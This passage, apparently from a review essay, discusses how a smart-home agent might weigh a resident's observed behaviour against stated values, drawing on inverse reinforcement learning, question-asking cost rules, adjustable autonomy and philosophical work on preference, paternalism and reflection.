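Their own method, Multitask Inverse Reward Design, produces this kind of uncertainty automatically. It simulates behaviour that follows one source for some share of the time and the other source for the rest, then finds a single reward function that would explain the mixture. Repeating this with different shares gives a range of reward functions. They prove that acting on any of these does no worse, by the true reward, than following the worse of the two original sources. This guarantee is useful if one source is roughly right, but helps little if both are badly wrong.

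They tested the method in a small simulated kitchen where the agent could turn flour into pasta or dough, and dough into cake or toast, but could not reverse any step. When one source favoured cake and the other toast, the ideal was to make dough, which both foods need, and then stop. Their method and a more cautious variant were the least likely to favour one source at the other's expense, though agents using them occasionally did nothing.

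Another test exposed a trade-off. One source strongly favoured cake, the other strongly favoured toast, and both mildly favoured pasta. The agent should save the flour in case pasta is right if both strong preferences might be wrong, but it should make dough if at least one of them is probably right. None of the seven methods tested could satisfy both requirements.

For Max, a reversible step might be a silent message on the television showing his boss's name. The programme would continue, and he could still answer or ignore the call. But the caller will hang up within half a minute, so the agent can't keep both options open for long. Many household decisions have a similar reversible step, such as warming a room by one degree instead of three.

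### When a question is worth the interruption

An agent that can estimate its uncertainty can compare the cost of a mistake with the cost of asking. Let p be the chance that Max endorses answering. If the agent takes the more probable action, it is wrong with probability min(p, 1 − p), the smaller of the two numbers. It should ask when:

cost of a wrong action × min(p, 1 − p) > cost of asking

Suppose a wrong action carries a penalty of 10 and a question carries a penalty of 2. If p, the probability that letting the phone ring is right, is 0.41, acting without asking has an expected penalty of 4.1, so the agent should ask. If p is above 0.99, the expected penalty is below 0.1, so the agent should let the phone ring. It should ask whenever p is between 0.2 and 0.8.

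The two kinds of mistake may not be equally bad. If wrongly silencing a call has a penalty of 10 but an unwanted ring has a penalty of only 3, letting the phone ring at 0.41 has an expected penalty of 0.59 × 3, or 1.77. That is less than the penalty of 2 for asking, so the agent should put the call through without a question. It should ask more readily if the answer will also apply later. At 0.95, a question isn't worthwhile for a single call, but the expected penalty for mistakes over the next 20 similar calls is 10, five times the penalty for asking.

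Jeon and colleagues propose a related rule for choosing between types of feedback. The robot picks the type that it expects to reduce its uncertainty most, and the designer can subtract a penalty for the human time each type takes. In their simulated tests, demonstrations were best at first, and comparisons between two options became more useful later for fine-tuning. In a home, this would mean watching residents for a while and then asking them questions. But the most informative question may be irrelevant to the current decision, and Krasheninnikov and colleagues note that a robot shouldn't ask about the colour of the walls when it is supposed to be baking a cake.

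The cost rule can fail because it relies on the agent's own estimate of its uncertainty. An agent that assumes people answer only 20 per cent of the calls they don't endorse will be almost certain about Max after ten calls, so it won't ask or discover that the assumption was wrong. The designer can reduce this risk by making the agent unsure of the assumption too. If the agent gives equal weight to 20 and 60 per cent, Max's ten calls produce a chance of about 0.58, and it asks.

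The calculation also assumes that Max gives the right answer. Serramia and colleagues argue that people tend to respond automatically when devices keep asking them about privacy. In their example, a user who objects to sharing data with outside developers agrees anyway because she wants to use the skill that requests permission. If a quarter of Max's answers were wrong in this way, the expected loss from asking at 0.41 would be 2 for the question plus 2.5 for mistakes. That is more than the 4.1 for acting without asking, so the agent would do better not to ask.

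### Adjustable autonomy and butler agents

Researchers had built simpler versions of this idea into home agents by 2010. In a system with adjustable autonomy, the resident decides how much the agent may do without approval. The Nest thermostat is a commercial example with two levels, Automatic mode and Suggestions mode.

*An Adjustable Autonomy Agent for Intelligent Environments* (Ball, Callaghan and Gardner, 2010) describes an agent whose autonomy the resident can adjust on a continuous scale. Each rule the agent learns has a confidence level, which grows when the resident repeats an action in the same situation. Only rules with high confidence can control devices. To reduce the agent's autonomy, the resident caps the confidence the agent can assign by itself, so that a new rule needs the resident's approval to take effect. The researchers imagine a row of sliders with separate settings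 for heating, lighting and security.

They tried a simplified version in a miniature room, where each part of the day lasted ten seconds. In both trials, the agent had to learn to turn the lights to maximum at night. At 100 per cent autonomy, it activated the rule after the user had turned them up six times. At 50 per cent, it reached its cap after three repetitions and asked the user to accept or reject the rule. The user accepted it. These two trials show that the mechanism works as designed, but not whether residents would like being asked or would set the sliders sensibly.

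A cap makes the agent ask about every new rule in that part of the home, whereas the cost rule would pick out the uncertain and important ones. But a cap is much easier to understand and doesn't depend on a probability that the agent may have miscalculated. A drawback of the full design is that a rule also gains confidence whenever it affects the home. A lighting rule that nobody likes but nobody bothers to override would gain confidence with use, although all rules also lose confidence over time.

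In *An Agent-based Approach for Adapting the Behavior of a Smart Home Environment*, Cavone, De Carolis and colleagues describe a "butler" agent that infers the resident's goals and arranges services to meet them, but should leave the resident "the last word on critical decisions." In their scenario, Jim, who is 73, is at home with a fever and sad because he can't go out with his friend. The butler infers that he may want to improve both his health and his mood, and selects a sequence of actions for each goal. Jim can accept, decline or change what it proposes, and the butler updates its model of him accordingly.

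Cavone and colleagues don't specify which decisions are critical. Under the cost rule, a decision could count as critical if a mistake would be serious enough to justify a question even when the agent is fairly sure. They also don't say how the butler should interpret a reversal, which might be a one-off exception or a sign that it misread the situation or Jim's goals. Their paper presents a preliminary design and reports no trial, so there is no evidence of how often such a butler would need to ask.

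### Questions in recent home agents

Language models have made it easier for agents to ask questions in ordinary words, and researchers now disagree about how much agents should ask. Sasha, an agent that people compared with IoTGPT, clarifies requests as part of its reasoning. Yu and colleagues, who presented IoTGPT, call for systems that interpret what users want with as little manual intervention as possible.

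*SMH-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for language-model agents in smart homes, uses a second language model to judge whether each question the agent asks is reasonable and necessary. To pass, a question must ask for key information missing from the request, such as which device or room the user means, and it must be clear and fit the conversation so far. It fails if the user has already given the answer, if the request was clear enough to carry out, if the question introduces unnecessary new assumptions, or if it is as broad as "What do you want to do?"

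These standards would prevent many irritating questions, but they are less suitable when a resident's habits and stated values diverge, because the request can still be clear. If Max said "put my boss through tonight", the agent would have all the information it needed, and a question about whether he still ranks leisure first would probably fail the standards. When his boss calls and Max hasn't asked for anything, there is no request to clarify. A benchmark for such cases would have to score questions by whether the answer changes what the agent should do, and would need simulated residents whose habits and stated values differ.

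How a question is asked also matters, particularly if people answer without thinking. *Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2024) tested a system that helps people work out what a value means to them. In the main example, an agent picks apples in a small grid of orchards, and the user wants it to be respectful. The system shows a few varied examples of the agent's behaviour and asks whether each is respectful and why. It then suggests what the user's judgments seem to depend on, such as whether the agent stays in its own orchard, and mentions other things they might consider, such as whether it picks up rubbish. Users can revise their answers before the system asks about the cases where it is least certain.

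In two studies, 21 people defined respect and nine others judged the decisions of autonomous vehicles. Their definitions varied widely, and Blair and colleagues report that the system captured them significantly more accurately than the baselines. A home agent could use the same method with Max by showing him five of last month's calls and asking which it should have put through, and why. He might reply that he wanted the two about a sick colleague and regretted the other three, which would give the agent a distinction that neither his ranking nor his call log contains. This would take several minutes, so the agent would do better to ask on a quiet Sunday than when the phone rings.

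## What behaviour and statements each show about a person's values

Asking Max about last month's calls helps because his call log and his ranking both leave things out. Even a complete record of a person's behaviour is compatible with very different values, and researchers have proved part of this mathematically.

### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

Q-learning produces behaviour from a reward. Inverse reinforcement learning instead searches for a reward function under which no other behaviour would have been better than the behaviour observed.

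Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, characterise all the reward functions that fit a given pattern of behaviour in this way. Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides, derives the condition such a reward must meet. In each situation s, the observed action a₁ has to do at least as well as every alternative a:

Σ P(s′ | s, a₁) × V(s′) ≥ Σ P(s′ | s, a) × V(s′)

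Here P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a leads to situation s′, and V(s′) is the total reward the person can expect from s′ onwards if they carry on as before.

A reward of 0 in every situation always meets the condition, because both sides are then 0. So one valid explanation of any log is that the person doesn't care what happens. Several more plausible rewards can also fit the same log. If Max heats the living room every evening, he may want a warm room for himself, or he may want his partner to come home to one. Both rewards fit the log until it includes an evening when his partner is away.

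Ng and Russell suggest choosing the reward that makes the observed behaviour better than the alternatives by the widest margin. This rules out the zero reward, which gives a margin of zero, but it can also make Max look more decided than he was, for example if he nearly left the heating off.

### A week of thermostat use, explained three ways

Observing people in more environments can remove much of this ambiguity, as long as they always do what is best for them. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They divide an explanation of behaviour into a reward function, which describes what the person wants, and a planner, which describes how the person turns wants into actions, biases included. This planner is unrelated to the planning software in SMASH. An explanation fits if applying the planner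 to the reward function gives the observed behaviour.

Suppose Max's schedule holds the living room at 19 degrees. On all five weekdays he comes home at seven and turns the thermostat up to 22. At the weekend, when he has been indoors all day, he leaves it alone.

| Explanation | What Max wants | How he decides | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort | 22 degrees after a cold journey, 19 otherwise | Well | Heat to 22 before seven on weekdays |
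| Thrift | 19 degrees every evening | Badly when he comes in cold | Hold 19 every evening |
| Reversed | 19 degrees on weekdays, 22 at weekends | He always picks the worse option | Hold 19 on weekdays, heat to 22 at weekends |

Each explanation fits all seven evenings and predicts the same behaviour next week. An experiment may not distinguish between them either. If the agent warms the room to 21 before Max arrives and he leaves the thermostat alone, he may already have been comfortable enough, or the warmth may have prevented an impulse he would have regretted.

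Armstrong and Mindermann prove that this problem is general. Any reward function is compatible with the observed behaviour, because some planner would produce that behaviour whatever the reward. They also apply an earlier result about an agent that has to guess the reward function. Whatever the agent does, its loss under some reward function is at least half the largest loss possible.

### Why the simplest explanation can be wrong

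The reversed explanation looks absurd, and a natural response is to have the agent prefer simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that can write an explanation out. They then construct three explanations that are very short and useless:

- Max wants nothing, and his planner just produces whatever he does.
- He wants exactly what he does at each moment, and always takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
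- He wants the opposite of everything he does, and always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

Any explanation that fits Max's behaviour must contain enough information to reproduce it, so it can't be much shorter than a description of that behaviour. Each of the three explanations consists of that description plus a few lines of code, so it is close to the minimum length. Reversing a sensible explanation also adds little length, because it only takes a minus sign in front of the reward and another in the planner.

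A sensible explanation probably has to be longer. The thrift explanation would need to specify how cold Max must be before his judgement suffers, and how much it suffers. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods. A full account of this bias would also have to explain why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine.

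The argument assumes a programming language in which the basic operations are short. Its claim that sensible explanations are longer is a conjecture, which Armstrong and Mindermann support with examples but do not prove. The conjecture is still hard to doubt, because even one bias requires so much detail. An agent that looked only for the simplest explanation could well settle on the second of the three useless ones, that Max wants whatever he does. Amadeus and similar systems start from much the same assumption.

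People reject the reversed explanation immediately, and they often agree about when somebody else is being irrational. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share normative assumptions, which they can't have learned from observation alone. Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, give examples of such assumptions, including that a person who is red in the face and shouting insults is probably angry, that this is not a good thing, and that moral values matter more than matters of taste. They consider a full list too complex to write by hand. A thermostat would need far fewer assumptions, perhaps starting with one that a resident who reverses his own change within ten minutes made it by mistake.

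The designer could instead program in the biases psychologists know about, but would miss the ones they haven't discovered. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) suggests models in which people make reasonable use of limited time and attention. In such a model, Max may turn the dial to 22 because it saves him working out that 20 would be enough.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider it practically impossible for a simple model to fully capture how people's preferences relate to their behaviour. They therefore work out how far behaviour can depart from each of the standard models before an agent draws faulty conclusions about the reward. For a home agent, this question is more useful than whether its model of the resident is correct, because any such model will be partly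 wrong.

### A viewer with an impulsive and a reflective self

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, describe a party guest who eats nearly a whole bowl of crisps. The host could conclude that the guest loves them and refill the bowl, when the guest hopes someone will take it away. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would probably be right.

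Their model is about online platforms, but it applies equally well to a television that starts the next episode automatically. The viewer has an impulsive self and a reflective self. After each episode there is a probability p that the impulsive self is hooked, in which case the next episode starts without any deliberation. Otherwise the reflective self decides whether to stop. It still wants more with probability q after each episode. An episode it wants is worth v on average, and any episode takes up time that would otherwise be worth W. If the viewer watches at all, the averages are:

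episodes watched = 1 / (1 − q) + p / (1 − p)

net benefit = (v − W) / (1 − q) − W × p / (1 − p)

In both formulas, the first term covers the episodes the reflective self wants. The second covers those that follow only because the impulsive self keeps going. With W at 1, four series might compare like this:

| Series | v | q | p | Episodes wanted | Episodes watched | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
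| Short series | 3 | 0.5 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| The same with cliffhangers | 3 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Drawn-out series | 1.5 | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Long, good series | 3 | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 10 |

An agent that counts episodes would rate the last three equally and all of them above the first. It would be right about the long, good series, but the other two leave the viewer worse off than the short one. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that these are the only two ways maximising viewing can fail to maximise benefit. Either the content is harder to stop watching, or it holds the viewer's interest for longer while offering less value each time. The second can happen even to someone with perfect self-control, for example if a course takes ten lessons to teach what one good lesson could.

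An observer can also misinterpret the absence of behaviour. If the cliffhangers in the second row raised p to 0.8, the viewer would watch six episodes on average and get no net benefit. If p rose any higher, he would stop watching altogether, because his reflective self can foresee how the evening would go. As p increased, his log would look like steadily growing enthusiasm and then show no viewing at all, although he still valued the episodes he wanted.

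Asking Max a few questions could tell these cases apart. If he says he meant to watch two episodes and the log shows five, the three extra ones correspond to a p of 0.75. Asking what he intended wouldn't distinguish the drawn-out series from the good one, since he meant to watch five episodes of each, but asking how satisfied he was would. Kleinberg and colleagues recommend both kinds of survey. They point out that platforms collect far fewer answers than clicks, and propose using the answers to find out when the behavioural data are trustworthy.

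Kleinberg and colleagues derive the model's results mathematically and don't fit it to data, so the results don't show how often any of this happens. The model also assumes that the reflective self's preferences are the person's actual ones. This is a normative assumption, and the results don't establish whether an agent should make it.

Gorman and Armstrong simulated a similar problem with a system that recommends one video a day out of 1,000. Five features of each video appeal to the user's preferences, and five exploit weaknesses such as a susceptibility to cliffhangers. When the system knew everything about the users and tried to get them to finish videos, they finished about 77 per cent of its recommendations. When it always picked the video they would most enjoy, they finished about 46 per cent. On a scale where 0 stands for doing something else, users averaged −2.4 with the first system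 and about +3 with the second.

The researchers chose the formula that gives weaknesses as much influence as preferences, so these figures are weak evidence about real viewers. Another result is more relevant to an agent that learns in the home. A system that at first knew only the users' preferences chose fairly suitable videos, but its choices got worse for the users as it learned their weaknesses from what they watched.

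### How closely people act on the values they state

Max could help settle the thermostat question by telling the agent that he wants to save energy, provided that what people say about their values has some connection with what they do. Bardi and Schwartz (2003), in *Values and Behavior*, compared the values in Schwartz's theory with common, recurrent behaviours in three studies. The strength of the connection depended on the value:

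| Relation to behaviour | Values |
|---|---|
| Strong | Stimulation, tradition |
| Moderate | Hedonism, power, universalism, self-direction |
| Marginal | Security, conformity, achievement, benevolence |

This is awkward for the SMASH scenario, because two of its three values, benevolence and conformity, are in the bottom row. Saving energy probably falls under universalism, which includes concern for nature, so a statement about saving energy should be somewhat more informative.

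However, people may act on a value even when it is only weakly related to behaviour, because these studies compare people with one another. If 95 people in 100 answer when their mother calls, knowing that one of them ranks family first hardly improves a prediction of whether he will answer, even if family is why he does. Social expectations may produce this pattern for benevolence and conformity, since they push people with different values towards the same conduct. A home agent instead needs to know whether Max acts on a value more on some evenings than on others.

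In *Are value–behavior relations stronger than previously thought?*, Lee, Bardi and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have usually found weak to moderate relations between values and behaviour. A correlation of 0.3, for example, would mean that differences in a value account for only 9 per cent of the differences in behaviour (0.3²). Lee and colleagues propose that the relation is stronger for values people consider more important, and examine this in a large, varied sample by estimating correlations at different levels of importance instead of one overall average. If they are right, the agent should rely more on the values Max puts at the top of his list than on the order of those near the bottom.

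An intention, such as "I won't take work calls after eight this week", is more specific than a value. It includes an action and a time, so the agent can check it directly. The agent could ask Max on Monday how many evening calls he means to take, then compare his answer with the log on Sunday. If he meant to take one and took four, the difference would be specific to him, unlike an average over other people, but it would not show whether he gave in three times or had three emergencies.

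### People who value privacy and keep the default settings

What people say about privacy often differs from what they do. According to research that Serramia and colleagues cite, people are deeply concerned about how companies collect their data online. Yet they ignore cookie banners or accept them blindly, and a large proportion of social-network users never change the default privacy settings.

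If choices reveal preferences, these people care less about privacy than they say. Serramia and colleagues favour a different explanation, privacy fatigue, the feeling that one has lost control and that protecting one's data is futile. Fatigue can turn into cynicism, where people stop protecting their privacy although they are still concerned about it.

This behaviour is weak evidence for either view. Keeping a default setting requires no action, and accepting a cookie banner is usually the quickest way to reach the page. But people give up nothing by expressing concern in a survey, so surveys may overstate that concern. Serramia and colleagues also rely on a normative assumption. They give the example of a user who lets an outside developer have her data, and stipulate that she really objects, so her consent counts as an error. She might instead have decided that the skill was worth sharing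 her data.

A home agent could test these explanations by offering residents one switch that stops data sharing without disabling any functions. If residents who say they are concerned use it, effort or the loss of functions probably held them back before. If they ignore it, their concern may be mild, or they may no longer believe such switches work.

Serramia and colleagues note that people who distrust smart speakers sometimes cope by limiting what they use them for, or in other ways. The agent may not record this. Someone who unplugs the speaker before a private conversation does so because they value privacy, but the log has only a gap for that period.

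### How the question affects the answer

Statements can also be inaccurate because of how and where the agent asks. If Max sets up the system with his mother in the room, he will probably say family comes first, whatever he thinks. People also tend to rate nearly every value as important, so the agent learns more by asking Max to choose between two values than by letting him approve of both.

Even a resident's sincere answer about their values may be too vague to act on. A thermostat can't choose a temperature from "saving energy" alone, for example. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues, 2025), a review of 172 articles, finds that guidelines for AI too often describe values in vague terms, so developers have to interpret them, which can lead to inconsistent results.

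Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which people judged their own values differently depending on the order of the questions. In another study they describe, participants disagreed about which choice in an experiment was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing the case for the other answer. Max might therefore give a different ranking if the agent asked about his mother before asking about television.

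Sometimes answers vary in this way because the person has no fixed view to report. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, and may not yet have a preference between some options. If Max has never compared leisure with work, the agent's question may prompt him to form a view on the spot. The agent could ask again a few weeks later, with the options in a different order, and rely more on the answers that stay the same.

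When people's statements are unreliable, companies have often used behaviour instead. Gorman and Armstrong describe how Netflix once based its recommendations on customers' ratings, then found engagement, and eventually retention, more useful for its business objectives. But a measure can serve those objectives better without being closer to what viewers value.

### Comparing choices with the reasons people give

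Asking people to give a reason for each choice produces statements about a particular situation. Liscio, Siebert and colleagues (2024), in *Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems*, use such reasons to estimate how people rank their values. In their example, someone who installed solar panels may have done so for the environment, to save money, for both reasons or for neither. The installation doesn't reveal the motive, but the owner can explain it.

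When a person's choices and stated reasons conflict, the method favours the reasons. Liscio and colleagues base this on the philosopher Samuel Scheffler's argument that valuing something involves treating it as a reason when deciding what to do. If a person has deliberated about a choice, the values behind it should therefore appear in their explanation. But if Max picks up the phone by reflex, he has no deliberation to report and may invent reasons afterwards.

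The data come from a 2020 survey about energy policy in Súdwest-Fryslân, a Dutch municipality. Each of 1,376 participants divided 100 points among six policies, and 876 of them gave at least one written reason, for a total of 3,229 reasons. Annotators labelled the values in these reasons, and the researchers used the five most frequent: cost-effectiveness, nature and landscape, leadership, cooperation and self-determination.

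The method starts with a table of which values are relevant to which policies, based on the reasons of all participants. It estimates a ranking from choices alone by giving each value the points of every policy that value is relevant to. It then revises the table for each person. If someone supports a policy and mentions one value but not another that ranked higher, the method deletes the link between the unmentioned value and that policy. A similar step resolves conflicts between the reasons a person gives for different policies, and a final step uses reasons to break ties.

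For example, a participant gives 60 points to having the municipality take charge, citing leadership, and 40 to letting inhabitants do it themselves, citing self-determination. The starting table treats all five values as relevant to both policies, so based on choices alone, each value gets 100 points. After the revisions, leadership has 60 points, self-determination has 40, and the other three values have none.

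Two evaluators familiar with the survey read participants' choices and reasons, then judged which of two values mattered more to each person. Where the evaluators agreed, estimates based on both choices and reasons matched their judgment 2.64 times as often as estimates based on choices alone. Estimates based on reasons alone did nearly as well as those based on both.

This supports asking for reasons, but the comparison put the choices-only method at a disadvantage. Cost-effectiveness was relevant to every policy in the starting table, so that method ranked it first or joint first for every participant, however they divided their points. A table that distinguished the policies better would have been a fairer test. The two evaluators also agreed on only 122 (45 per cent) of the 269 comparisons they both judged, and nobody asked the participants whether the rankings were right. If two informed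 people with both kinds of evidence agree less than half the time, a home agent's estimate of Max's ranking is likely to be uncertain too.

Liscio and colleagues also tested a way to decide whom to ask for clarification. A language model labels the values in each reason a person gives, and the system consults the people whose choices suggest a value ranking most different from the one their reasons suggest. In a simulation that used the annotators' labels as the participants' answers, this worked no better than picking people at random. Large differences were common, with the two rankings differing by an average of 8 out of a possible 20 for five values. The system also tended to select people who had written few reasons, because a ranking based on one or two remarks consists mostly of ties. A home agent could easily mistake a resident who has said little for one whose choices conflict with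 their stated reasons in the same way.

### Which divergences each source can detect

An agent needs both sources to notice a divergence at all. To explain one, it may need either or both. For the six possible explanations of why Max answers his boss after ranking leisure first, the evidence divides roughly as follows:

| Explanation | What behaviour can show | What Max could add |
|---|---|---|
| Weakness of will | Little, unless he also tries to prevent it, for example by leaving his phone in another room | Whether he regrets answering |
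| Justified exception | Whether the calls he answers have something in common, such as a second attempt within ten minutes | Whether that was his reason |
| Change of mind | When his habit changed | Whether his values changed or only his job |
| Outside pressure | Whether he treats callers with no power over him differently | What he would do if his job were safe |
| Value captured incorrectly | Almost nothing | Which value he thinks the call involves |
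| Someone else answered | Whose voice it was, or where Max was at the time | Who else uses the phone |

Behaviour is most useful for questions about when and who. It can also reveal a change that Max hasn't noticed or has forgotten to tell the agent about. To learn what he regrets or what he means by a value, the agent depends almost entirely on what he says.

Max's answers don't remove the need for normative assumptions, because speaking is also behaviour. A man who always did the opposite of what he wanted could also say the opposite of what he meant, and talking to him would not reveal this. The agent therefore has to assume that Max is usually trying to tell it the truth. This is more plausible than assuming he wants everything he does, but it is least safe when he is acting under outside pressure, since someone who fears for his job may not want to admit it to a device that keeps a record.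 In that case, how he treats other callers would be better evidence than his answer.

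## Which should decide when behaviour and stated values conflict

Even if the agent learned exactly why Max answers his boss in the evening, it would still have to decide whether the phone should ring. More evidence can't settle this, as Gabriel (2020) explains in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*. People can be mistaken in what they do or what they believe, and facts about their actions and beliefs don't alone determine what an agent ought to do. Someone has to judge whether Max's choices or his considered views have more authority over his evening.

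The phone call in the first case is over in seconds, so a longer-lasting case is also useful. Ruth tells her home agent that saving energy matters a great deal to her, but she keeps her living room at 23 degrees all winter. The agent could hold the temperature at 23, lower it to 20, or mention the mismatch to her.

### The search for true preferences

An agent that lowers the temperature treats 23 degrees as Ruth's mistake. Many economists treat inconsistent choices similarly. They reconstruct what a person would have chosen without errors of reasoning, and judge policies by how well they satisfy those preferences. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, argue that the preferences these economists try to reconstruct often don't exist. They take the term "preference purification" from the philosopher Daniel Hausman, though in a reply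 to him, *On the Econ within*, they acknowledge that he doesn't fully endorse the approach they criticise.

One of their examples is an experiment with coffee mugs. Students who could choose between a mug and money valued the mug at a median of $3.12, while students who already had the mug and could sell it back wanted $7.12. Owning a mug for a few minutes is a poor reason to more than double its value, so the answers look irrational, but the experiment doesn't show which price is wrong. In another example, workers choosing a free snack for delivery a week later were more likely to pick an unhealthy one if they chose in the late afternoon, when most of them were probably hungry.

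Ruth's heating could easily work the same way. If she set next week's schedule while she was cold, she would probably choose a higher temperature than if she set it while warm from carrying the shopping upstairs. The agent could detect that the two choices conflict, but it couldn't determine which one to correct.

Infante and colleagues argue that purification assumes an "inner rational agent", a flawless reasoner trapped inside a psychological shell. They test the idea by imagining Joe, who takes cake or fruit in a cafeteria depending on which is at the front of the counter, and SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but unlimited attention, information, intelligence and self-control. SuperReasoner knows how much good the fruit would do him and how much he would enjoy the cake. But Infante and colleagues know of no argument that some formula must combine these facts into one correct choice.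 If no such formula exists, he can take whichever is at the front without making an error. Perfect reasoning might leave Max just as undecided between his programme and his boss.

Infante and colleagues accept that some choices are plainly mistakes. When energy suppliers offer the same product at different prices, a customer who picks a more expensive tariff has almost certainly misunderstood it. Ruth's agent could safely assume that she would rather pay less for the same heat. Choosing between 20 and 23 degrees is different because neither is objectively better. They also say it may be reasonable to describe a drug user who keeps trying and failing to quit as having two conflicting decision-making systems. Max would be closer to that case if he locked his phone in a drawer every evening and then went to get it.

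This criticism is strongest against an agent that guesses what a wiser Ruth would want. Ruth has said that she wants to save energy, so the agent doesn't need to imagine a wiser version of her. But her statement may also be distorted. Infante and colleagues point out that people's judgements of their own happiness also depend on what they happen to be thinking about.

*The Econ within or the Econ above* defends the idea behind purification by appealing to structural rationality, which concerns whether a person's attitudes fit together. On this account, the defence doesn't need a perfect reasoner inside anyone's head. Structural rationality seems a better basis for a home agent, since the agent can notice that Ruth's stated value and her thermostat setting don't fit together. But it can't infer from the mismatch alone which of them she should change.

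### Paternalism and unambiguous choices

Even if Ruth were mistaken, the agent might not be entitled to correct her. Thoma (2020), in *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics*, describes an ideal, shared by many economists, of deferring to people's own views about what is good for them and overriding those views only for the sake of others. People may hold this ideal because they value autonomy or because they doubt that outsiders know better. Ruth's thermostat setting and her statement both express her own view, so the ideal doesn't automatically favour behaviour.

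Robert Sugden, one of the critics of purification, proposes not judging outcomes. As Thoma explains, his opportunity criterion counts a person as better off whenever they gain options without losing any. Adding a voicemail button to Max's screen would pass this test. Secretly diverting his calls would fail it, because he could no longer answer them. But the criterion doesn't settle which default to use when both leave Max the same options. If he can answer a call or send it to voicemail whether or not the phone rings, the agent still has to decide whether it rings. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein make a similar point about the cafeteria, where some food has to go at the front.

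Thoma agrees with much of Sugden's criticism and states it as a dilemma. If people's "true" preferences are actual mental states, every inconsistent choice must be due to weakness of will, which is implausible. If they are only what people would want under ideal conditions, they may be a poor guide to what people want now. Someone who already knew everything publicly available might not want to read, but that is no reason to take books away from someone without that knowledge.

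Thoma's solution relies on a method from the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel. It first discards choices that are clearly mistakes. In the remaining choices, one option counts as unambiguously better than another if the person never chooses the second when the first is available. If the person chooses differently in different conditions and neither choice is a mistake, the method does not settle which option is better.

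Suppose Max answers eight of his boss's calls and leaves two unanswered. Neither answering nor ignoring the calls is unambiguously better. If he missed the two only because he was in the shower, they don't count, and answering is better. If he heard them and chose to keep watching television, the agent has to count them and can't tell which option is better. That is less helpful than a Q-value but probably reflects the evidence more accurately.

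Ruth chooses 23 degrees every time, so the method supports 23 unless her choices rest on a mistake. They might, if she thinks a higher setting warms the room faster. With on-off heating it doesn't, so she would be wasting energy. Thoma's version of the method judges such mistakes by the person's more basic aims, and saving energy may be one of Ruth's. So even this defence of choice uses stated values as evidence of the aims a choice was meant to serve. But the agent can't assume that saving energy matters more to her than being warm.

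Thoma's *In defence of revealed preference theory* (2020) answers a different criticism. Opponents argue that nobody can infer people's preferences from their behaviour without knowing something about their minds, particularly their beliefs, which seems to defeat the theory's purpose. Thoma replies that a theorist needs mental states only to describe the options people choose between, and can still treat the preferences themselves as patterns in behaviour. In Max's case, the agent would have to know whether he was choosing between answering and watching television, or between answering and risking his job. This makes revealed preference a more workable way to describe Max, but it doesn't establish that an agent ought to give him more of whatever he chooses.

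### Desires about desires

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued in 1971 that people have desires about which of their desires should move them to act. For example, one drug addict may hate his craving and wish he didn't act on it, while another is content with his. Both take the drug, but only the second acts on a desire he endorses.

This distinguishes the two men who answer the same calls, one contentedly and the other with regret, and gives an agent a reason to treat them differently even though their records match. Ruth's case is less clear because neither her desire to be warm nor her desire to save energy is a desire about a desire. On Frankfurt's account, the agent would ask which of the two she wants to act on when she reaches for the dial.

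Gary Watson objected in 1975 that a desire about a desire is still only a desire, and asked why it should have any special authority. He gave that authority instead to people's judgments about what is worth doing. Someone can strongly want something and see no value in it, as Max might when he grabs a ringing phone. On Watson's view, Max acts freely when what moves him agrees with what he values.

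This does not always favour an agent like SMASH, which acts on Max's ranking, because the judgement that matters to Watson is about what is best in the situation, all things considered. "Leisure before work" is a general summary that Max gave months ago. If he decides tonight that a colleague's emergency matters more than his programme, that judgement is newer and more specific, so reflection supports letting the phone ring despite his stated ranking.

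One reason the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen gives for not treating choices as a measure of welfare is that people adapt to hardship. Gabriel quotes his remark that someone with few opportunities and little hope "may be more easily reconciled to deprivations" than people who grew up in better circumstances. A pensioner who has spent forty winters in a cold house may never turn the heating above 16°C, and an agent that learned from her behaviour would keep the house cold. Asking her might not help, because adaptation can distort what people say as much as what they do, and she might sincerely reply that 16 is plenty.

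Sen also argues that people sometimes act from commitment, doing what they think is right even when they expect to be worse off. Ruth may keep the room at 23 because her elderly father visits most afternoons, even though she would be more comfortable at 20. Her choice is then deliberate, but it is poor evidence of what she finds comfortable. An agent that lowered the heating for her benefit would defeat her purpose.

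### When behaviour is better than judgement

Frankfurt and Watson both give reflection authority over impulse. The philosopher Nomy Arpaly challenges this with the example of Mark Twain's Huckleberry Finn, who helps Jim escape from slavery. Huck believes he is helping to steal someone's property and ought to turn Jim in. When he gets the chance, he can't bring himself to do it, and he thinks this shows how bad he is.

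Arpaly argues that Huck acts well, and for good reasons. He has come to see Jim as a person like himself, and this moves him even though he can't turn it into a principle. His feelings respond to reasons that his judgement leaves out. A person in this position can act better, and sometimes more rationally, by failing to do what they think they should. An agent that enforced Huck's stated values would have helped send Jim back into slavery.

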